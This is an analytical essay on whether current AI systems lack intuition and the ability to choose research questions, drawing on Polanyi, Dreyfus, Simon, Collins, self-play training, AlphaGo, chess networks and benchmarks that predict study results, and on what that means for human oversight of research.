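# Do current AI systems lack intuition and the ability to choose questions, and what would that mean for human stewardship?

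## The claim and the terms it uses

People who work with artificial intelligence (AI) often say that the systems do well at work somebody has already specified, but badly at sensing where an answer lies before they can show it and at deciding which questions deserve an answer. Most of them conclude that people will have to keep directing the systems. This view appears in research laboratories, business schools and popular technology sites, and it is older than the electronic computer. It has become pressing because AI companies now hand parts of scientific research to these systems, including research on AI itself, and how much of that work people should keep depends partly on whether the view is right.

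As an argument, the claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems lack intuition.
2. AI systems cannot choose relevant questions.
3. So people must remain the stewards of AI systems.

Stewardship means that people set the aims of AI systems, decide what is worth doing, check the results and take responsibility for them. In the strongest form of the argument, an AI system may beat any specialist at proving a stated theorem or fixing a stated fault in a program, but people still have to set the direction of the work.

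The conclusion follows from the premises only if good work requires intuition and well-chosen questions, and if the people in charge have both and can apply them to machines that work much faster than they do. The premise "AI systems lack intuition" also describes the models of a particular year, so it cannot by itself support the claim that "people must remain", which has no end date. Someone could also reject both premises and still accept the conclusion, because they think a person should answer for important decisions however able the machine is.

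The argument has no single author. An early form of it appeared in 1843, in Ada Lovelace's translation of a French article by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, and the long notes she added while working closely with Charles Babbage. The article was about Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. In the last note, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything"; it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. One job she proposed for it suggests how she saw the division of labour. Several astronomers had calculated the small corrections that the Moon's orbit needs because the Sun also pulls on it, but only 101 of about 295 such numbers agreed exactly across their results. Lovelace noticed the disagreement and thought it worth the machine's time, and the engine could recompute all the numbers without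 slips.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, gave a modern version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that finding the right question or hypothesis is much harder than solving a conjecture, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. He added that this ability separates great scientists from good ones, according to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). But Hassabis supplies only the premises, and he also said that a system with all human cognitive abilities, including creativity, could be five to eight years off. TecnoAndroid's *AI senza giudizio* ("AI without judgement"), an Italian popular article, contains both the premises and the conclusion, with people keeping the choice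 of problem and the decision when to stop. It cites Hassabis in support but describes the failing as something no later version will simply fix, which is close to the opposite of his forecast.

### Two senses of intuition

Intuition can mean recognition, a quick judgement that draws on experience and involves no explicit steps. A parent in the next room can tell from a baby's cry that it is hungry and not in pain. A radiologist glances at a scan and knows that something is wrong before she can point to it.

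Intuition can also mean insight, an idea that goes beyond routine extension of what is already at hand. For example, someone without a screwdriver might think to tighten a loose screw with a coin, and Einstein arrived at relativity from evidence that other physicists also had. *The link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Hassabis's "Einstein test" of whether a model with only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity. Albergotti's answer for today's models is "probably not".

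Popular versions of the claim tend to conflate recognition with insight, which is a problem because the case against machines is much weaker for recognition. The Scientific American essay *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* flatly denies that machines have judgement, but it accepts that modern neural networks can pick out a friend's face or a tumour by weighing huge numbers of faint clues at once. Scholars have disagreed for decades about how far machine intuition can go. Herbert Simon did not share Hubert Dreyfus's doubts, while the sociologist Harry Collins sides with the doubters in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*.

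### Three levels of question choice

"Choosing questions" is just as loose. At the smallest scale, it means asking an information-seeking question, one asked to get a missing fact during a given task. For example, a friend who offers to book a restaurant asks how many people are coming, and a statistician about to analyse a drug trial asks how the doctors decided which patients got the drug.

Experiment selection is deciding what to test next once the problem has been chosen. If a lamp will not light, someone might check either the bulb or the fuse first. Similarly, a biologist who suspects twenty genes but has the money to switch off only three has to choose which three.

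Problem choice means deciding which problem is worth working on. A family with some savings may have to decide whether to fix a leaking roof or pay the daughter's tuition first, and skill at roofing won't help them decide. Lovelace made a scientific choice of this kind when she picked out the lunar tables.

Researchers often use the term "research taste" for the judgement behind both experiment selection and problem choice. It applies only to judgement made before the outcome is known. This timing matters for measurement because almost anyone can tell a good experiment from a bad one once the results are in.

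A person can have some of these abilities and hardly any of the others. A six-year-old often asks "why?" but has almost no trained recognition, and many excellent diagnosticians have never started a line of research. Machines' abilities can be just as uneven. An online form that can't be submitted without an order number seeks information in a mechanical way, but nobody would trust it to choose a problem.

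AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the world champion at the board game Go. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, counts it among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", partly because of its famous move 37, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Hassabis, whose company built AlphaGo, uses it to show what AI still lacks. In a podcast summarised in Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026), he said that AlphaGo found new strategies, but that no AI system can yet invent a game as elegant as Go. The two men disagree less than it seems, because Sutton is describing insight within a game whose rules and goal people had fixed, while Hassabis is talking about inventing the game, which is much closer to choosing a problem.

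### How the systems work

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers, arranged in layers) that developers train first to predict text and then to answer requests and carry out tasks. In the prediction stage, a program feeds the network a passage, compares the network's prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the numbers to make the real continuation more likely. After training on an enormous amount of text, the network can plausibly continue almost any passage, including a question.

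Many current models also write out their reasoning before the final answer, and in that text they may try an approach, check it and go back. This complicates any test of recognition, which by definition involves no explicit steps. If a model writes ten pages before answering, it may be right for reasons other than recognition. A model that answers at once is doing something like what the radiologist does at first glance.

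An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code runner or a web browser. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command, in a loop that can continue for hours.

Models are also trained on verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute by checking whether an answer is right. For example, a model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer many times. The program gives 1 to each attempt that ends in the right answer and 0 to the rest, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make text like that in the successful attempts more probable. The general name for learning from such scores is reinforcement learning. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by late 2025 the developers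 of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, with striking gains where answers are easy to verify.

This provides a plausible mechanism for the premise about questions. Sutton describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means producing different options, testing them and keeping what works. A plain language model can produce any number of options, but it can't keep the good ones without some way to evaluate them. A machine can do the evaluation in Go, programming and formal mathematics. But a research direction may take years to show results, and specialists may disagree about it even then, so developers have no quick check to train against. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same example of work that is hard to reach with reinforcement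 learning. The mechanism explains why problem choice would lag, but doesn't show that the lag is inevitable, because skills learned on checkable work might carry over to other work. How far they do is still an open question.

### Why "repetitive" is the wrong word

The older, blunter claim that AI is good only at repetitive tasks no longer fits current systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure of task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run a model on the same tasks. A curve fitted to the model's results gives its 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR updated the measure in a November 2026 post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,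 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, puts the new time horizon for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week.

Figures from real work are lower but support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents independently completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, up from 23% in March. These are OpenAI's internal estimates about its own product. Still, a programming or research task that takes a skilled person half a day is not repetitive in any ordinary sense.

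Agents have roughly even odds of success on week-long tasks in METR's set, but inside OpenAI they have similar odds on tasks of only a few hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes such gaps as proof that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do on messy work. Part of the gap may come from how METR built its original task set. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR itself acknowledged that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. The benchmark therefore left out much of what defenders of the claim care about.

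A better term than "repetitive" is "well-specified", or perhaps "normal science", which the analytics professor Keith McCormick borrows from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. It means the daily work of testing and refining existing ideas. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI Is Great at "Normal Science," but Breakthroughs Still Belong to People* that McCormick thinks AI excels at this work. This is a large concession, because normal science is most of what scientists do.

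### What would count as evidence

Each ability needs its own test. In the table, chance level means the score that random guessing would get.

| Ability | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Without written-out steps, models judge unfamiliar cases at chance level, or far worse than experienced people do | Models match experienced people on cases that their training text cannot have contained |
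| Insight | Specialists can trace every promising idea from a model to earlier work or to a hint from its user | A model reaches a correct idea that specialists find new, with no such hint |
| Information-seeking questions | Models guess when a task lacks a necessary fact | Models ask for the fact that matters, and do not pester the user when nothing is missing |
| Experiment selection | Once someone has run all the candidate experiments, the models' picks look no better than random ones | The models' picks, on record beforehand, turn out as well as those of researchers |
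| Problem choice | Problems that models propose are trivial, or lead nowhere | Problems that a model chose, with no person filtering the list, later prove important |

A single clean success would refute the premise that AI systems cannot choose questions. The claim that they usually do not is harder to refute and more useful to anyone deciding how closely to supervise a system. Testing it requires success rates for both AI systems and people attempting the same task under the same conditions, since people also pick dull problems. The training data matters too. A test of whether a model could arrive at Einstein's ideas means little if the model has read Einstein, so a fair test needs a model whose training text stops before 1905.

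Some versions of the claim can't be settled by measuring performance. The Scientific American essay says that judgement requires a system to have something at stake and to care whether it is right. A critic who holds that view could still deny that a machine has judgement after it had chosen excellent problems for ten years.

The conclusion about stewardship needs a different kind of evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) links how closely people need to supervise models to whether the models reason as people do. The need for supervision can be partly measured by testing whether supervisors catch the errors that matter and whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. Bhardwaj's *The limits of AI* raises the separate issue of responsibility. It argues that people must ask the questions and take responsibility for the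 decisions, and recalls the Dutch welfare scandal, in which a system flagged thousands of innocent families as possible fraudsters. A system with better judgement would presumably have flagged fewer of them, but somebody would still have had to answer to the families it wrongly flagged.

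## Arguments from theory for and against machine intuition

Some philosophers and scientists doubt machine intuition on theoretical grounds. Their four most relevant arguments concern tacit knowledge, scientific communities, training, and changes of framework. The arguments differ in how much they would rule out if correct, and each implies something about where models should fail.

### Tacit knowledge

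The oldest of the four arguments goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle was one of his examples. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the speed and the angle of the fall. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula for that curve, and learning it wouldn't keep anybody upright. Polanyi thought scientists rely on this kind of knowledge when they sense that a problem is promising.

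Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, used a similar idea to argue against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the time followed rules that programmers had written, but Dreyfus argued that expertise doesn't consist of rules. A beginner at chess follows rules such as "don't give up a queen for a rook", but a master sees which move to make, and will probably make up a rule if required to state one. His argument holds only if nobody can state expert judgement as rules and computers can only follow rules that somebody has stated.

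Walker (2025), in *The Death Of The Scientist*, cites the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who denied that a universal scientific method exists, and adds that most scientists invoke the method only when writing for peer review. If so, a program that followed the textbook steps of science would automate only the way scientists report their work.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, thought expert intuition was much less mysterious. He and William Chase showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master put back about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. The master had therefore memorized many familiar patterns, each of which could bring a suitable move to mind, but did not have a better memory in general. Simon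 later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". By that definition, a machine could have intuition too, if it could acquire the patterns.

Neural networks can learn skills from examples, which undermines Dreyfus's second premise, that computers need explicit rules. Nobody gives a network the rule for telling one face from another, and after training no engineer can say how it tells them apart. This is close to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. AlphaGo learned to judge board positions in much the same way.

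Dreyfus recognised the difference and changed his objection. In the 1992 edition of his book, he argued that the examples in any set are alike in countless ways, so a network may learn a similarity that no person would care about. He thought a network could generalise as people do only if it had human needs and something like a human body.

Some well-known errors fit this later objection. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe two that Nikhil Anand got from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Anand asked how likely a dead cat was to be alive a day after being put in a box with a radioactive isotope. The model answered 50%, which fits Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. Anand also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat, in a boat with room for both. The model proposed several trips, as in the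 riddle that also includes a wolf and a cabbage.

These are failures of recognition, but they also show that the model can recognize patterns. It gave the famous answer because the question resembled a famous puzzle. Psychologists have observed chess masters making a similar mistake, missing a short win because the position suggested a longer one they knew.

If Simon was right, models should have good quick judgement where their training included many examples, and poor judgement elsewhere. If Dreyfus's later objection is right, some errors should persist no matter how many examples a model is trained on, and they should be concentrated where a person would rely on everyday experience, such as knowing that a dead cat stays dead.

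### Membership of a scientific community

The sociologist Harry Collins, who sides with the doubters, thinks tacit knowledge belongs to groups. He notes that English did not exist before there were English speakers, and that no single speaker controls how it changes. He thinks science works the same way, because researchers who run into something unforeseen have to work together to invent the language to describe it.

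Collins spent 45 years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. From this and other case studies, he and Thorne argue that new science begins in talk within small, closed groups of experts and is written down only later. On this view, language models lack the judgement that experts pass on in those conversations, because the models learn mainly from written text.

Their example from laser building shows what text can leave out. In the early days of one type of gas laser, many scientists followed a correct circuit diagram but built lasers that didn't work. They had put a heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it. People who had spent time with a successful group mounted it upside down above the laser. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential. Builders could do this without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation was published only later.

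The same kind of knowledge tells scientists what to ignore, which is a large part of choosing problems. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked their main type of detector. One of them said the author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all declined to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, the journal's papers mostly cited each other, and the paper looked to them like a typical cranky attack on relativity.

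Several of those reasons look like things a program could check. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, but they object that statistical measures of relevance would rule out every radical idea from the start. The worry is fair, but a physicist who skips papers by unknown authors in unknown journals runs the same risk. Two of the physicists said so, and one mentioned the danger of missing an unknown Einstein.

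Collins and Thorne also ran a small experiment based on the Monty Hall puzzle. One of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat. Switching to box B raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. A goat gives milk and meat, and a car may have no petrol, so a sensible contestant might want the goat and stay with box A.

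In April 2025, all 20 models on Collins and Thorne's panel advised switching. None considered that the goat might now be worth more, whereas all ten people in the comparison did. The difference is striking, but the comparison wasn't quite even. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and excluded two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. They also explained the original puzzle to the people first, which would draw attention to the one thing that had changed, while the models got only the question.

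Collins and Thorne expect models to solve this puzzle within a year or two, because people will have written about it. They think this explains why ChatGPT got an earlier variant, with glass doors, wrong in 2023 and right later. They don't deny that better training methods can improve models, but they think many apparent gains in reasoning come from changes in what people have written. This account doesn't easily explain one of their own observations. Collins made up a version in which the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They say that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

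Testing each generation of models on new puzzles could settle the matter. If newer models fail as often as older ones did, Collins and Thorne are probably right that the improvement comes from the written record. A lower failure rate would mean that something besides the written record has improved.

Their argument also implies that machines should do well in sciences where experts already agree on the basic entities and methods. Collins calls such fields "hypernormal" and gives molecular biology as an example. He is less impressed by BACON, a program by Simon and his colleagues that reportedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins says the program's data already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the pattern from the noise.

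One reply is that machines might not need to join a human group. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* raises the possibility that AI systems will produce science in concepts that do not map onto human ones and communicate it in ways that suit other AI systems, which would give them a scientific language of their own. But this is a forecast, and the essay notes that people have so far decided which questions were worth studying.

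### Rewards for answers and for questions

A more concrete argument concerns how models are trained. Developers cannot quickly check whether a research direction is good, and people usually write the training questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Absolute Zero* that standard training with verifiable rewards still depends on tasks put together by human experts. A model can therefore make millions of attempts at problems without ever choosing which problem to work on.

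The obvious reply is to reward AI systems for asking questions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has long argued that curiosity can be a training signal. According to *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he proposes rewarding a learner for how quickly its improving predictions make observations simpler to it.

Suppose a learner needs 1,000 bits to store a recording, then studies it and finds a pattern that reduces this to 900. The learner receives a reward of 100. It receives nothing for television static, which still takes 1,000 bits after study, or for a tune it already knows by heart. Researchers call this reward learning progress because the learner is rewarded for whatever it is currently getting better at. A related measure, expected information gain, scores a question by how much uncertainty the answer should remove.

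Absolute Zero applies a version of this to language models. One model plays two roles, the proposer and the solver. Training goes through these steps:

1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use unsafe functions or give different outputs on two runs. Otherwise it records the output, which provides an answer key without any human help.
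3. The solver gets part of this material and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. The training procedure rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for tasks of useful difficulty, and adjusts the model for both roles.

The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, *s*, over several attempts at the task. If *s* is 0 or 1, the reward is 0, because the model has little to learn from a task that the solver never or always solves. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − *s*. For example, the reward is 0.75 if the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, but only 0.125 if it succeeds in 7.

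This is a rough substitute for learning progress, since it measures how hard a task is now rather than how much the model improves by practising it. Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for a task that the solver gets right just once. The cut-off is also sensitive to luck. If the solver can do a task one time in twenty, it will still fail all eight attempts about two times in three, and the proposer will then get no reward.

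Even so, the method worked. Zhao and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter model that other developers had already trained on text and code, and gave it one trivial example program. Its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on programming tasks it made itself. Comparable models trained on programming problems collected by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

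In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found that the proposer's questions got harder during training. But when they allowed many attempts at each test problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, the original model did at least as well as the trained one. Training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, which counts against reading the gains from self-play as insight. They tested only two small models, so larger ones might behave differently.

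They also tried a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, with 2 successes in 8 earning 0.5 and 4 in 8 earning 1. Accuracy fell slightly, so the exact target for difficulty may matter less than the rest of the system.

None of these rewards depends on importance. A program that shuffles letters for no purpose would earn the same 0.75 as one that does a calculation biologists badly need, if the solver got each right in 2 of 8 attempts. Developers could train a model on people's preferences between research ideas, but then the standard of importance would come from people again.

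Children are the usual example of learners who set their own questions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that babies learn like scientists, by running experiments and updating their beliefs on the evidence, according to New Savanna's *Alison Gopnik, a conversation with Tyler Cowen* (2026). In one series of her experiments, children worked out which blocks, or combinations of blocks, made a box light up when placed on it. In some versions with an unusual rule, young children did better than adults, who tended to assume that a single block was responsible.

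Gopnik doesn't see language models as learners of this kind. She calls them "cultural technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2025), like writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others have found out. The comparison is strongest for a model that only continues text. An agent that can run code and see the result has at least some of what the children had with the box, and Absolute Zero adds a reason to try new things. But children's exploration isn't problem choice in the full sense either, because a child can learn how the box works without having judged that boxes were worth studying.

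If training explains the weakness, models should choose questions well when a program can quickly score them by difficulty or information gained, and badly when a question's value takes years to appear. The weakness should also shrink as developers find better rewards. If it doesn't, it probably has another cause.

### Changes of framework

A model could become extremely good at prediction and still miss the ideas that matter most. Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that most machine-learning systems reduce prediction error on data whose categories people chose in advance. A new framework introduces new categories and may not predict any better than the old one at first. Training a system to predict better therefore does not particularly favor a change of framework.

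His main example is cholera. In the mid-nineteenth century, William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found that they were highest on low ground. Farr thought bad air collected there, but the low districts were closer to the polluted Thames. An AI system trained on his records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit, and that would have been useful. But nobody had recorded anything about microorganisms in the water, so the system couldn't have found the cause in those records.

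In a more recent case, Djajadikerta reports, a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted orbits accurately but had no representation of gravity. Walker makes a similar point about AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without explaining the physics of how they fold.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses general relativity as his test case. When Einstein began work on it, Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learned only from prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. It might also have selected the extra planet over curved space, because curved space complicates the theory before simplifying it.

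The best reply is that a conflict between two successful theories, as well as a prediction error, can be a reason to look for a new one. Such a conflict bothered Einstein, and Zahavy accepts that a modern AI system searching the scientific literature could plausibly notice it. He also thinks a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity from them, but he doubts it could come up with the assumptions. This leaves a narrower gap than his title suggests, since noticing that two accepted theories can't both be true is a good way to find a problem.

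The cholera example also applies to some systems better than others. A statistical model limited to Farr's columns cannot add another, but a language model can suggest one because its training text covers far more than his table. Today's models have been trained on text about germs, so a test here also needs an early training cut-off, as with Einstein. Having eyes, a body and colleagues did not prevent Farr from getting it wrong.

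Developers could also reward systems for simple theories. Djajadikerta mentions AI Feynman, a program that looks for the simplest equation that fits the data. It recovered all 100 equations in a test set drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, where earlier software had found 71. But people had cleaned the data and picked the variables, and the equations were already known. Simplicity is also an unreliable guide to truth. J. J. Thomson's simple model of the atom, with electrons set in it like plums in a pudding, fitted what physicists knew but was wrong.

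If Djajadikerta is right, AI systems should produce many good results inside existing theories and very few new frameworks. A model that had read physics only up to 1904 would probably patch the theory of the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, as Hendrik Lorentz did. A model that dropped the ether unprompted would be strong evidence against his view. He already sees signs of narrowing in a study of 41 million papers, in which research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. However, scientists chose those topics, perhaps because AI tools work best where data is plentiful, so the study is weak evidence of what a machine would choose.

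### Today's training and any possible machine

Of the four arguments, the argument from training describes the most clearly temporary limit, because developers can change what they reward. The limit in Zahavy's version of the argument about frameworks sounds more permanent, since he calls language models "structurally incapable" of the leap to new axioms. But according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he also suggests building an agent that could make this leap by intervening in simulated worlds, for instance by cutting a lift cable to see what happens. If this worked, the limit would apply to learning from text, not to machines in general.

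Collins and Thorne can also imagine a model that learns by sitting in on an expert group's conversations, though they think it would first need something like a general apprenticeship in physics. They warn that it would be dangerous to feed a model speech without the boundaries that scientific groups maintain. In his 2026 essay, Collins answers "Not yet" to the question of whether anyone can build a machine that fully mimics human intelligence.

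Dreyfus's later objection is the most far-reaching, because it applies to any machine without human needs and a human body. But it concerns whether a machine would judge as people do, not whether it would judge well. The best chess engines win with moves that grandmasters can't fully understand. To conclude that such a machine would judge badly because it judges differently, Dreyfus's followers need to add the premise that good questions depend on human concerns.

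The rules of chess define what counts as winning, but what counts as a good question in medicine depends at least partly on what people care about. Skill at prediction won't decide, for example, whether to study a rare fatal disease or a common mild one. A machine might still learn what people care about from what they write and do, and apply that standard more consistently than a funding committee would. But the standard would still come from people, who disagree about it and sometimes change their minds.

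## Tests of quick judgement: games, study results and training runs

Researchers can test recognition, the quick kind of intuition, more directly than the other parts of the claim. If Simon was right about recognition, a network trained on enough examples should do well at it. Board games gave the first clear results because the winner is clear and computers can generate unlimited practice games.

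### AlphaGo and move 37

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so not even a computer can work through all the continuations. AlphaGo's designers therefore gave it a "policy network", which proposes moves without searching through continuations. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained the network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, adjusting it to assign a higher probability to the move the human player made. On positions held back from training, its top choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. It took three thousandths of a second to choose each move.

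They then improved a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Without looking ahead, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations before every move. Pachi was only as good as a strong amateur, but it is still hard to call the copy's skill anything other than recognition.

The complete AlphaGo did look ahead, using the policy network to decide which moves to explore. Its search scored each move by adding a bonus to the move's average result so far. The bonus was proportional to the policy network's probability for the move, divided by one plus the number of times the search had already tried it. If two moves with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.0001 have equally good results, the search will try the first about 3,000 times before it tries the second. A value network estimated who was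 winning in the positions the search reached, and AlphaGo combined this estimate with the results of quick simulated games.

In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where human tradition strongly discouraged playing so early. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*, and AlphaGo's policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game. According to Google DeepMind, Lee had thought the program was merely a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move.

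Move 37 is an awkward example of machine intuition, because the quick judgement AlphaGo had learned from human games gave the move a probability of only one in ten thousand. AlphaGo played it because its search eventually tried it and the results looked good. Recognition still played a part, since the value network, trained on 30 million positions from self-play, also judged positions without searching ahead.

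Move 37 looks more like insight. Experts found it new, and nobody had hinted at it. However, AlphaGo could test the move repeatedly against a fixed definition of winning before playing it. A scientist with a strange new idea usually can't do that, so the move is weak evidence about insight in fields where checking is slow.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a program could play chess by recognition alone. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a top chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers) to predict Stockfish's estimates from the board alone. On each turn, the network rates every legal move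 once, and the program plays the highest-rated one.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. It also found the whole sequence of moves in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain these results, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

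The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, or that ratings from the two groups of opponents aren't comparable. People also tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing won games. It could switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when all the top moves looked winning, so the network had a little help from search.

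The network's quick judgement came from search done earlier, when Stockfish labelled the examples, much as a grandmaster's comes from years of slow analysis. The skill does not depend on copying Stockfish. A network from the Leela Chess Zero project, which learned from games against itself, also plays at grandmaster level without searching during play, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

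Language models haven't acquired this skill from text. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that no language model is known to play competition-level chess by reasoning in words. Simon's account would predict this, since reading about chess provides far fewer positions than playing it. Language models should have a better chance in fields where most of the experience is written down, such as published science.

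### Predicting what a study found

BrainBench tests whether models can predict results in neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result. An altered abstract might report that activity increased when it had decreased. The test is to pick the real abstract.

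Software calculated how probable each version was according to the model, and counted the more probable one as the model's answer. The models wrote out no reasoning, so this tests recognition alone. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% on 200 cases, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4% and guessing would give 50%. The people who rated themselves most expert on a case reached only 66.2%.

The main worry is that the models had read the real abstracts during training. Luo and colleagues checked for statistical signs of memorisation and found them for the Gettysburg Address but not for the abstracts. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, though the earlier papers were more likely to be in the training data. A model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, none of which could have been in the test, still beat the experts.

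Even a model that hasn't memorised the answers could find them without predicting anything, because the altered abstract is a real text that somebody has changed, and the changes may leave traces. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, call the task easy for this kind of reason, and note that even a small fine-tuned model gets over 80%. Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when they got only the sentences that differed, so the models must have used the background and methods as well. That rules out clumsy wording as the whole explanation, but a model might still be checking whether an abstract is internally consistent, which is easier than forecasting a result.

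*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by leaving out the result altogether. Its 405 questions cover experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all from papers published after March 2025, later than the training data of the models tested. Many require a number or a written prediction rather than a choice from a list. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

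The models and the experts were about equally bad at predicting overall, but the experts were better at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on experiments they thought were impossible to predict, and about 80% of the time on those they thought most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the experiment. For a scientist deciding which experiments to skip, knowing which predictions to trust matters more than average accuracy, because a prediction is useful only if someone knows when to rely on it.

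BrainBench seems to contradict this, since its models were more often right when they were more confident. But Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the gap between the probabilities the models gave the two abstracts, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. A model's probabilities may therefore contain information about its reliability that is missing from its written answers, although the tasks differ too much to be sure.

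### Which of two research ideas will work?

Wen and colleagues built a test closer to a researcher's daily decisions. A model reads descriptions of two ideas from AI research, such as two methods for bypassing a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which did better on a set of benchmarks. In every test pair, at least one idea was published after the main model's training data ended. The system could look up papers, but only those from before that date.

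Without special training, the best models of the time did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners, and its accuracy on 1,585 new pairs rose to 77%. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help, leaving its accuracy at about 48%. The skill it gained looks like recognition learned from past cases, much as a researcher learns from years of reading results.

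A paper usually reports that its own new method won, so a model could score well by always choosing the idea that sounds newer. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found that accuracy barely depended on which idea was newer. Accuracy also held up when they attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas.

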